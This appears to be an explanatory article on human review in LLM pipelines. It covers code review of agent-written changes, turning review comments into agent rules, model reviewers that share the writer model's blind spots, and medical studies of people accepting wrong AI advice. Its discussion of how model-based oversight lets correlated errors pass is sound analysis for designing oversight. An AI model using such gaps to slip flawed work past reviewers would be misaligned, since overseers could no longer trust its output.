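# Human review in LLM pipelines: what happens when the reviewer is removed or replaced by another model

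## What a human reviewer does in an LLM pipeline

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a large body of text to produce text, including program code. An LLM pipeline is a workflow in which such a model produces work, such as a change to a website's code, a summary of a doctor's visit or a reply to a customer, that passes through further steps before anyone uses it. In many pipelines, one step is human review, in which a person reads the output and can accept, correct or reject it before it takes effect. Some teams now give this step to a model reviewer, a language model that judges another model's output, and others drop the step.

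In 1976 Michael Fagan formalised code inspection at IBM, with long meetings in which a group read a program line by line. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studies the lighter practice that has largely replaced it, in which a colleague reads the change on screen and leaves comments. Coding agents have strained this practice because they write code faster than people can read it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes widely differing responses. Guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating-system project require a person to review every change, while the software company StrongDM forbids human review in its instructions to its agents.

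### One change, from request to release

Suppose a developer wants one internal service to fetch data from another. She describes the task to a coding agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The agent first reads the project's context file (often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md), where the team keeps its instructions. It then writes the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before anyone merges it into the codebase.

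Next, the code must compile, pass the test suite, and pass a linter, a program that searches for known bad patterns. These automatic checks are strict and take little effort to run, but they catch only problems someone has thought to write a check for. Here the agent has forgotten to add the new connection to the team's allowlist of internal connections, which defends against attackers who trick a server into calling addresses it should not call. No test covers the list, so every check passes, but the call would fail in production.

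A colleague now reads the change, sees that the entry is missing and comments on the line. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the developer who asked the Copilot agent for a pull request cannot provide a required approval herself, so another reviewer must approve it. The agent adds the entry, the checks run again, and the colleague looks at the new version and accepts it. Someone merges the change and the team releases it to users.

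### Finding errors and writing rules

The story so far shows only error detection, which benefited the one pull request the colleague repaired. Bacchelli and Bird found that 44% of the programmers they surveyed at Microsoft ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing. But only 78 (14%) of the 570 review comments they sorted concerned defects, and 65 of those dealt with logic errors such as a wrong condition. Comments on readability, unused code and better practice were twice as common as comments on defects. The study provides little evidence of how many errors reviewers catch, since nobody knew how many defects they had missed, and it predates LLM-written code by a decade.

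The missing allowlist entry is a real error. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes it in a report on a Microsoft platform of more than 35 services. After a reviewer's comment, the team wrote a rule that whoever registers a new internal connection must add it to the allowlist. The rule's entry in the instruction file includes a reference to the comment and to item 9 of a checklist that the agent runs before it submits code. Writing such rules is the reviewer's other main function. A person notices that a kind of error will recur and writes an instruction, a test or a rubric line (one requirement on a list used for judging output) that changes all later work.

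In that team, the reviewer supplies the comment, and the engineer who receives it decides whether the mistake would plausibly recur in a different context. If so, a rule goes into the file, which the agent loads at the start of every later session. Of the first 18 rules, seven came from human reviewers, four from automated review bots, four from the team's own analysis and three from failures in production. Human review was the largest single source, though 11 of the 18 rules came from elsewhere. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty take its seven rules as a sign that it gives the best raw material, but the count doesn't measure the quality of the rules.

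They also tracked nine kinds of error after the matching rule was in place and saw none of them again in 74 "exposures". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure adds up every later session for each of the nine rules, across only 11 sessions. Some of those sessions were incident investigations or repository upkeep, in which the agent may have had no chance to make the mistake. There was also only one team and no control group. Still, the mechanism is clear enough, and other teams describe it. In the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic advises users to add to the context file when the agent makes the same mistake a second time or when a code review catches something it should have known.

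Rules vary in how strictly they constrain the agent. Anthropic warns that the agent treats the file as context and may not follow it, so a team that wants to block an action needs a hook, a script that runs before the agent acts. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team that turns review comments into documentation. Where documentation falls short, the team turns the rule into a custom linter whose error message includes instructions for fixing the fault. People also have to maintain the rules. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty's team had one rule requiring the agent to dispose of every object of a certain type after use, and another forbidding it to dispose of one particular object of that type. Someone had to notice the conflict and narrow the broader rule.

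People also write rules for model reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 55% of the respondents asked about AI review had put their team's or repository's expectations into reusable instructions for it, or had seen others do so, and 25% had added human feedback from review sessions to those instructions, or had seen others do so. When a model reviewer performs well in such a team, part of its performance comes from the people who kept correcting it. A team that measures this performance and then removes those people has measured the model and their corrections together.

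Review also makes a person accountable for the change. It spreads knowledge of the code through the team too, as Houck (2026) stresses in *What are code reviews even for?*

### Five arrangements

Teams fill the review step in five main ways.

- Full human review. A person reads every output before it takes effect.
- No review. Output that passes the automatic checks goes straight into use.
- Review by the same model. The model that wrote the output judges it, usually in a fresh session with a different prompt. Lopopolo's team leans on this: OpenAI's agent Codex reviews its own changes, asks for further agent reviews and revises until all the agent reviewers are satisfied. People may review but need not.
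- Review by a different model. The hope is that the second model has different blind spots. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, recommends two differently built reviewers for high-stakes code on these grounds.
- A model first, and a person for part of the work. Meta's RADAR system, as Houck describes it, puts selected low-to-medium-risk changes through automated review and sends riskier ones to people.

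"No human review" can therefore mean any of three different things, and we can't tell which from StrongDM's ban on human reviewers alone. The distinction between the same model and a different one is also unclear, because two models from one developer may share much of their training and therefore some of their errors.

In the last arrangement, it matters a good deal which changes people read. They may still find defects that the model missed if they read the riskiest changes, but if they read only the changes the model flagged, the pipeline will miss any defects in the rest.

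A model can already formally act as a reviewer. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a repository setting, off by default, that lets Copilot submit an approval that counts toward the required number of approvals.

### Measures, and a running example

Comparing these arrangements requires a few measures, all of which can be illustrated with one invented pipeline. The pipeline produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are defective. A human reviewer reads all 1,000 and flags 80, of which 60 are defective and 20 are correct. These figures are illustrative, and how well real reviewers do has to be measured.

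Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 100 of which contain an error, and makes 80 complaints, 60 of them about real errors. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds, here 60 of 100, or 60%. A false alarm is a complaint about correct output, here 20 of 900 correct outputs, or about 2%. Precision is the share of complaints that point at real errors, here 60 of 80, or 75%. An escaped error is one that passes review and reaches use. If the team fixes everything the reviewer finds and no later step catches the rest, 40 errors escape.

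None of these numbers is enough on its own. A reviewer who flagged all 1,000 outputs would have a detection rate of 100% but a precision of 10%, and the team would soon stop listening. Detection and false alarms often rise together, but not always. When OpenAI gave a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole repository and let it execute code, the reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

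Kappa measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a second reviewer also complains about 80 of the 1,000 outputs, and 50 of these are outputs the first reviewer complained about. Both reviewers pass 890 outputs, so they agree on 940, or 94%. But two people who each complained about 8% of the outputs at random would agree on about 85.3% of them. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement and is (0.94 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.59. The correction matters most when defects are rare. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it agrees with the first reviewer on 92% of the outputs but has a kappa of 0. A high kappa doesn't prove that the reviews are good, because two reviewers can agree closely and miss the same defects.

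Suppose the reviewer notices that many of the defects are of one kind and writes an instruction that reduces the total number produced from 100 to 50. If she still detects 60% of defects, she finds 30 and misses 20.

| Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 50 |
| Human review (60% detection) | 40 | 20 |

The reviewer has halved the number of errors that reach users, but she looks worse if judged by her catches, because she now finds 30 errors where she used to find 60. If she leaves, her rule stays in the file, so escaped errors rise to 50 rather than 100, and the team may conclude that it can manage without her more easily than it feared. The table leaves out the loss of any further rules she would have written. A model with the same 60% detection rate would look like an equal replacement if only detection rates were compared.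 But if she would have written a second rule as good as the first, defects would have fallen to 25 and escapes to 10, whereas escapes stay at 20 if neither the model nor anyone else writes new rules.

A rule may mostly remove errors that review was already catching, because people write rules about errors they have seen. The example assumes instead that the rule removes defects evenly, including those the reviewer would have missed. In the extreme case, all 50 prevented defects come from the 60 she would have found. Then 40 still escape, and as long as she stays, the rule saves correction work without improving the released output. If she is removed, the same rule holds escapes at 50 instead of 100. The rule's value therefore depends on who is reviewing, which is another reason to count rule-writing separately from detection.

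### What "load-bearing" claims

Human review is load-bearing if quality falls when a team removes that step and leaves the rest of the pipeline alone. This is true of the invented pipeline because of the numbers assumed for it. It could easily be false of a real one, because the reviewer may approve changes without reading them, or a later testing stage may catch the same errors.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that human review fails for most software. He writes that people who review agent-written code end up rubber-stamping it because the code looks right, the tests pass and careful scrutiny takes too much effort, and that agents can meet every stated goal of review more cheaply. This is a position paper that draws on earlier studies and adds no measurements. Monperrus would still keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code, and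 he concedes that a model may overlook the faults that its own family of models tends to write.

Osmani insists that a person must own the decision to merge, but he no longer expects anyone to read every line, and he has agents sort his own queue of pull requests by risk. The two therefore hold similar views on routine changes. They disagree about errors of omission. Osmani thinks a model reviews the code it is given and rarely flags a requirement that nobody wrote down. The allowlist entry was such a requirement until a reviewer's comment led the team to write it down.

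Even if a pipeline depends on human review, another model might be able to do the reviewer's job. Removing the reviewer and replacing the reviewer therefore need separate tests, and both tests need time. In the example with the rule in place, a team that dropped review would see escaped errors rise from 20 to 50 in the first batch of 1,000. There would be no such jump when a rule that a reviewer would have written goes unwritten.

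## Theory: when a second model can stand in for a person

Replacing a human reviewer with a model works only if three conditions hold. The reviewing model's errors must be independent enough of the writing model's that it doesn't miss the mistakes the writing model makes. It must have the information needed to recognise a mistake. And judging the work must be easier for it than doing the work. None of these conditions requires a human, and a human reviewer can fail any of them.

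### Independence

Take the pipeline with 1,000 outputs and 100 defective ones, leave out the added rule, and put a model in the reviewer's place. Suppose half of the errors are shared errors, which the reviewing model tends to miss for the same reason that the writing model made them. Both may have learned the same outdated way of calling a library, for instance, so the faulty line looks normal to both. The reviewer finds 20% of the shared errors and 90% of the rest. It catches 10 + 45 = 55 errors and lets 45 through. In general:

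escaped errors = E × [s × (1 − d_shared) + (1 − s) × (1 − d_other)]

Here E is the number of errors, s is the fraction that is shared, and the two d's are the reviewer's detection rates on shared and other errors.

If the same reviewer checks a different system, which also makes 100 errors but shares only 10 of them with the reviewer, it finds 2 of those 10 and 81 of the other 90, a detection rate of 83%. A team that had measured the reviewer on that system would think it far better than the human reviewer, who finds 60%, even though it is slightly worse than her in the team's own pipeline.

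A person can catch more of the errors a model misses than a second model with the same blind spots. If the first model misses 45 errors and 40 of them fall in the shared blind spots, the second model misses all 40 and finds 90% of the other five, leaving an average of 40.5. A person who finds 60% of the 45 leaves an average of 18.

| Review step | Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
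| Model alone | 45 |
| Person alone | 40 |
| Model, then a second model with the same blind spots | 40.5 |
| Model, then an independent person | 18 |

The person and the model are about equally good on their own (60% and 55%), so the difference between 40.5 and 18 escaped errors comes almost entirely from the example's assumptions about overlap. The example assumes that the second model finds none of the 40 shared errors. If it found 20% of them, 32.5 errors would escape. The example also assumes that the person's misses are independent of the model's. If she found 40% of the shared errors and 80% of the others, she would still find 60% of the original 100, but 25 errors would get past the pair instead of 18.

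Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, puts the same point in a more general form, building on older work on software reliability:

P(escape) = average error rate of the writer × average miss rate of the reviewer + covariance

The covariance is positive when the reviewer is weakest on the tasks where the writer errs most. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks are hard for both models. The writer gets 50 of these wrong, and 50 of the other 900. The reviewer misses 80% of errors on the hard tasks and 10% elsewhere, which averages 17% over all tasks. Multiplying the writer's 10% error rate by this average predicts 17 missed errors per 1,000 outputs. The actual number is 45, and the covariance is the difference, 28 per 1,000. Ghanem proposes to measure this dependence as the ratio of the reviewer's miss rate on the writer's own errors to its miss rate on errors from other sources. In the example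 this is 45% over 17%, or about 2.6, where independence would give 1.

Two models can make the same errors because they share training, or because one sees the other's work. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an agent that misreads a requirement and then writes both the code and the tests from its misreading, so the two agree but are both wrong. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if it doesn't pick up the misreading from the first agent's code, explanation or tests. Even in a fresh session, a second agent running on the same model may tend towards the same interpretation.

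Repeating a check helps less when the checkers are related models, because the errors that survive one check are the ones most likely to pass the next. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives an example in which half of the answers start out wrong and a single check passes 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, about 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, the figure is 4.7%. After ten checks it is 1.8%, compared with about six in a million if the checks were independent. If there are errors that the models never catch, further checks cannot remove them; in the running example, these would be the 40 shared errors. Adding checks can also make the results worse, because reviewers also reject correct answers, and a long series may eliminate those faster than the remaining errors.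 Han, an independent researcher, tested the theory only on synthetic data.

Real models' errors clearly overlap, though how much has to be measured. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten model judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap between models from the same developer.

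People share errors too, which is an argument against insisting that the second reviewer be a person. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that people had written separately to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent, since some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem replies that a human reviewer needs to be independent only of the writing model, not of other people, and that people and models learn differently enough to make this likely. The evidence offered for this is indirect. For example, doctored images that reliably fool image classifiers have much less effect on human viewers. A person can also easily lose her independence by reading the model's verdict before forming her own, because her misses then start to follow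 the model's.

Type checkers and memory-safety tools can also provide an independent check. They don't share a language model's tendencies, so Ghanem prefers them wherever they exist. But they detect only some kinds of error, which is how the missing allowlist entry got past every automatic check.

### Information

Suppose a support pipeline drafts a reply telling a customer that she has 30 days to return a coat. The reply is correct if the shop's policy allows 30 days and wrong if it allows only 14. The text is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who sees only the text will flag it equally often in both. Even a very capable reviewer can therefore catch a larger share of the wrong replies only by raising the false alarm rate by the same amount.

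Information theory has a general statement of this limit, the data-processing inequality. If a verdict depends on the facts only through the text, then

I(facts; verdict) ≤ I(facts; text)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Rereading the text, reasoning about it for longer or passing it to a larger model can bring out what the text already contains about the facts, but can't add to it.

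*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) applies the inequality to model reviewers and gives a real example. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system answered that the three retrieved passages didn't allow an estimate. The answer was cautious and fluent, and nothing in it hinted at an error. A model reviewer that saw only the answer found no problem in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the answer, because one passage gave a price range per square foot. Across the paper's experiments, the information shown to the reviewer mattered more than the choice of reviewer model.

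A reviewer model can also draw on its general knowledge. With information about typical return periods, it might flag a reply that promised a 300-day return period. Kumar and colleagues call this source partial and unreliable, and it helps little when the facts are local, as they are in most firms.

Much of what a human reviewer knows is specific to her team and its work. She may have been in the meeting where the customer explained what the feature was for, so she notices when the code does what the ticket says but not what the customer wanted. She knows policies that the team follows but hasn't written down, as with the allowlist entry before the reviewer's comment. She remembers that a similar change brought the service down last spring. She also knows how the output will be used, for example that one report goes to a regulator and another to a colleague who will double-check it. According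 to Kumar and colleagues, general-purpose model reviewers typically get the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a rubric or a reference answer. Standard templates have no slot for the policy the system was meant to follow or the tools it called.

But this argument is about access to information, and it applies equally to people. A contractor who opens an unfamiliar change knows no more about last spring than a model does. The team can also give the model the policy, the ticket and the incident log, and the model can read all of them for every change, which few colleagues would do. So a person has an advantage mainly when the relevant fact isn't written down.

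Ghanem also keeps a role for people where there is no fact yet about what the system should do. If a requirement is mistaken, or doesn't cover the case, every check against it will pass. She argues that only the people the system is for can settle what it should do, because they are the ones entitled to decide. Giving a model every document wouldn't help, because the decision isn't in them.

Giving a reviewer more context can also make it less independent. The easiest context to provide is the writer's own explanation of the change, but that explanation can pass the writer's misreading on to the reviewer. The reasoning in *Who Verifies the Builder?* implies that a reviewer should get the original requirement and the policy, and assess the change before it sees the writer's explanation.

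### Checking must be easier than producing

Even a reviewer that can see everything must be able to tell good work from bad. Proponents of model review hope that judging work is easier than producing it, and that a model can therefore catch errors it would have made itself.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a quantity, the generation-verification gap. One model (f) writes many answers, another (g) scores them, and only the answers with good scores remain. The gap is the resulting rise in average quality, J:

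gap(f, g) = J(f's answers after filtering by g) − J(f's answers)

In the running example, 90% of the outputs are correct before review. If the model reviewer removes the 55 errors it catches and nothing else, 900 of the remaining 945 outputs are correct, or 95.2%. The gap between that and no review is 5.2 points. Removing the 60 errors the human reviewer catches would give a gap of 5.7 points. A positive gap shows only that review by the model is better than no review. Whether the model can replace the person depends on how their gaps compare.

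Other papers define the gap differently. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) says it exists when a procedure for choosing among several candidate answers is right more often than a single attempt. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) compares a model's accuracy on questions like "What is the capital of France?" with its accuracy on questions like "Is Paris the capital of France?" These measures can give different results, because a model may be good at rejecting wrong answers from other sources but poor at rejecting its own.

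The gap between finding an answer and checking it is best established in mathematics and computer science. Finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once can take an enormous search, while checking a proposed route takes a single pass along it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that models in one experiment learned to check such routes without learning to find them. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that for some generation tasks, checking is fast but producing a valid output is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Similarly, a small program can check each step of a formal proof that took years to find, and running a test suite is far easier than writing the code it tests.

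A model may be unable to check answers even when checking is easier in principle than producing them. Song and colleagues tested models on small sudoku puzzles, where anyone can verify a finished grid by checking the rows, columns and boxes. Only the largest models gained noticeably from filtering their answers by their own verdicts. One with 72 billion parameters solved about 9% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. On trivia questions, the gain was below one point at every size. These were base models from 2024, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the specific sizes no longer matter much. A more durable finding is that filtering helped more when the checker was stronger and less when the model writing the answers was stronger, because a strong writer's remaining errors are harder to spot. The same presumably holds for human reviewers, whose ability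 doesn't improve with each new model.

Davidson and colleagues report more encouraging results for facts. They trained models from four open families on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could recall it. When the models were then trained on other material, they could still recognise facts for longer than they could recall them. This may differ from the trivia result because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own, and a model that has strongly learned something false will both write it and approve it. However, when Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both versions when checking. Such a reviewer would approve last year's return policy unless the prompt included the current one.

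For design, style and novelty, the gap is much less certain. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that it should be larger in creative work, because the writer has to search for something both good and new while the judge only has to look at the result. But the paper adds that the judge's verdict in such work is an approximate impression of quality. Choosing outputs by that verdict raises their average quality but doesn't guarantee the quality of any one output. Novelty seems even harder to judge, since calling an idea new is a claim about everything that already exists.

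Checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when many answers are correct, the writer needs to find only one of them, while the checker must be able to judge any answer submitted. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving one an extra link, but it can be difficult to decide whether two large, tangled networks have the same structure. Much software presents the same problem. There are many safe ways to write a login page, and a developer who uses a familiar one has an easier task than a reviewer who must rule out every security hole in an unfamiliar one.

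A reviewer's lack of objections can also be weaker evidence than it appears. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using language models for economic theory, notes that a model's failure to break a proof written in ordinary prose does not certify the proof, and that a faulty lemma will pass if it seems right to both the model proposing it and the model checking it.

### How much checking a person will do

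So far the person has found 60% of the errors regardless of circumstances. In practice she decides how hard to look. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model that decision for a worker who is neither lazy nor gullible and simply weighs costs against benefits. (The course module *The verification divide* gives the paper's venue as ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.) The worker does a task herself or delegates it to an AI system, and if she delegates, she chooses how much effort to put into checking. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. Her chance of a correct result is

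P(success) = (1 − d) × p_w + d × [p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w]

where d is the probability that she delegates, p_w and p_a are the chances that she and the AI get the task right, and φ(s) is the share of the AI's errors that she uncovers with effort s. She gains from success, loses from failure and pays for her effort.

For any level of checking, her payoff is linear in d, so it is best for her to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny difference in how well she checks can decide which. In the example used for the paper's plots, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and she gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. If the effort of doing the task by hand lowers her payoff by 1, the formulas put the switch at a checking ability of about 0.35 on the paper's scale. Just below this level she does everything herself, and just above it she delegates everything and catches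 about a third of the AI's errors. Her success rate then falls from 75% to 74%. She is better off because she saves effort, but her employer, who cares more about the result, is worse off.

A reviewer in an LLM pipeline usually no longer has the option of writing the output herself, so she can only choose whether to check it. The model also has a threshold here. If the first bit of effort finds too little to be worthwhile, it is rational not to check at all. Above the threshold, effort rises gradually in the basic version of the model, but it jumps if a quick glance finds almost nothing. This is probably true of a large code change that the reviewer has to understand before she can find any fault in it.

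The benefit of checking is also proportional to the AI's error rate. This makes the most favourable row in the table above less plausible, because it assumes the person still finds 60% of the remaining errors after the model reviewer has removed 55. With fewer than half the errors left, she would get less than half the benefit from checking. If her detection rate fell to 30%, 31.5 errors would escape instead of 18. It would have to fall to 10% before she added no more than the second model did.

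Huang and colleagues show that the sharp switch depends partly on their simplifications. The switch becomes more gradual if heavy delegation carries its own rising penalty, or if tasks vary in difficulty. In their analysis, paying workers for visible checking also makes more of them check. The model covers one worker with a fixed ability to check, leaves out learning and loss of skill, and gives no effect sizes. To illustrate how the model could be fitted to data, but not to test it, the paper uses 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. The clinician matched the expert panel on every finding in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone did so in 36.8%. By the model's measure, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors.

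### The case for the model

This calculation doesn't apply to a model reviewer, which can read every output and doesn't tire or lose interest as errors become rare. In the running example, the human reviewer finds only five more errors than the model, and only because she reads all 1,000 outputs. If she read a random 900, she would find 54, fewer than the model.

The second model can also run many times, and whether this helps depends on why it misses shared errors. Suppose it has no fixed blind spot and each run has an independent 20% chance of finding any given shared error. Ten runs would then find 89% of the shared errors and nearly all of the others, so about 5 errors would escape instead of 40. More runs would also produce more false alarms. If each run wrongly flags 2% of the correct outputs, also at random, ten runs would flag about 165 of the 900. Han's floor applies to errors that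 the model misses every time, so a team needs to know whether its model misses the same errors on every run.

Errors that two models share may also be hard for people to find. The writing model, the reviewing model and the colleague may all miss a timing fault that appears once in a million requests, and a stronger model may be the first to find it. To match the person in the example, the model reviewer would need to find 30% of the shared errors rather than 20%. That is a small improvement by the standards of the field, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, so the fraction of errors they share would also rise.

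Ghanem argues for keeping people in specific roles but cites the strongest result against that view. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems allowed no human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws. They also found 18 unknown flaws that human developers had left in real open-source software. The systems hadn't written the planted flaws, so their 86% detection rate is more comparable to the 83% in the example than to the 55%.

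## Experiments on how well people review model output

The running example assumes that a reviewer finds 60% of the errors in what she reads, which is close to a figure from software engineering. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) cites 2008 research by Capers Jones in which formal inspections found 60–65% of latent defects and most forms of testing found around 30%. But people wrote the code in 2008, and formal inspection is the slow group reading that Fagan introduced. A single colleague reading an agent's pull request on screen may find far less. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told LeadDev that people who review code all day get tired and start approving everything. Silent approvals (approvals without any written comment) are a likely symptom.

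Most of the newer experiments come from medicine, where researchers can plant errors in a model's advice and compare each reviewer's decision with a known correct answer. Software is harder to score, partly because human raters often disagree about the same code patch.

### How many wrong answers get past a reviewer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system in which a language model searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions.

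CORA helped the physicians, but a review step needs the physicians to improve on CORA's answers, and the study's counts imply that they didn't. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physician ended up with the correct answer in 31 of these, or about 34%. CORA was right in the other 644 decisions, but physicians still finished with a wrong answer in 67, mostly because they stuck to their own mistake. In total, the physicians' final answers were wrong in 128 decisions, compared with 92 if CORA's answers had been used without review.

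In all 31 decisions where a physician avoided CORA's error, the physician had answered correctly before seeing CORA's answer. In the 44 decisions where the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, no physician reached the correct answer. This suggests that physicians avoided CORA's errors because they had first answered independently, and a reviewer who starts from the model's answer has no such answer to fall back on. The study didn't test reviewers who saw the model's answer first.

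CORA's lead over the physicians may also be inflated because the questions came from public benchmarks, which its language model, Llama 4, may have seen in training. On questions written from newer case reports, Llama 4 with CORA's search got only 62% right, though those questions were open-ended, so the scores are not directly comparable.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with planted errors that supports the same conclusion. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included criticising AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted the model,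 according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because three of the second group's recommendations were sound, the average over all six cases probably understates how much the errors lowered scores on the other three.

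That trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study in which flawed advice was worse. Wrong AI recommendations lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their baseline.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

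| Reviewers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatology physicians with CORA | 90% | 34% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |

The researchers, not a language model, wrote the suggestions shown to the radiologists, so that experiment measures trust in supposed AI advice rather than the use of a real tool. The two tasks also differ too much to rank the two groups of reviewers. Still, reviewers in both experiments accepted most of the wrong advice, so a team that assumes its own reviewer catches 60% of errors should have evidence for that rate.

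Some evidence from real clinics looks more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is good evidence that the physicians didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show how often they would have caught its mistakes.

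### When the model is better than its reviewer

CORA outperformed its reviewers before they saw its answers, and a large body of experiments suggests that human review tends to make results worse when the model is better than the reviewer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The combination performed better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

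The average combines two opposite results. Adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better at the task, but adding people produced a loss of 0.54 against the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at classifying images of birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People classified 81% of the bird images correctly alone and 90% with the AI's help. On the hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

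Most of these systems were not language models. The analysis also found no clear effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023 (*Confirmation bias*, 2025), which gave some reason to think the loss was fading. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People and AI together scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of people or AI alone. The second figure rests on only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers. It also slightly overstates the loss, because picking the better of two noisy measurements after the fact tends to overestimate how good the better one is.

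The update itself came from an LLM pipeline. Model agents searched for papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent from another developer found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

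Trials of physicians using language models fit the pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians benefited from the AI whether it gave the first or second opinion, but physicians with the AI still showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

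### Merali's trial

If the balance depends on whether the human or the model is better, human review should become less useful as models improve. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tests this most directly. In this preregistered trial, over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, such as analysing a test of four checkout page designs, choosing a steel supplier or planning a response to a public-relations crisis. Merali randomly assigned them to one of 13 language models or none. Participants earned $15 per task, plus another $15 if experienced professionals from the same field graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

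The savings in time are less certain than Merali's headline result that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. That trend treats people without a model as if they had one from November 2022, so part of the 8% may be the difference between having a model and having none. Among people with a model, ten times more training compute (the computation used to train it) was associated with about 6% less time, which is not statistically distinguishable from no saving. The same is true of the saving from having any model at all, since people with one finished 143 seconds sooner on tasks that took about 26 minutes, with a standard error of 116 seconds.

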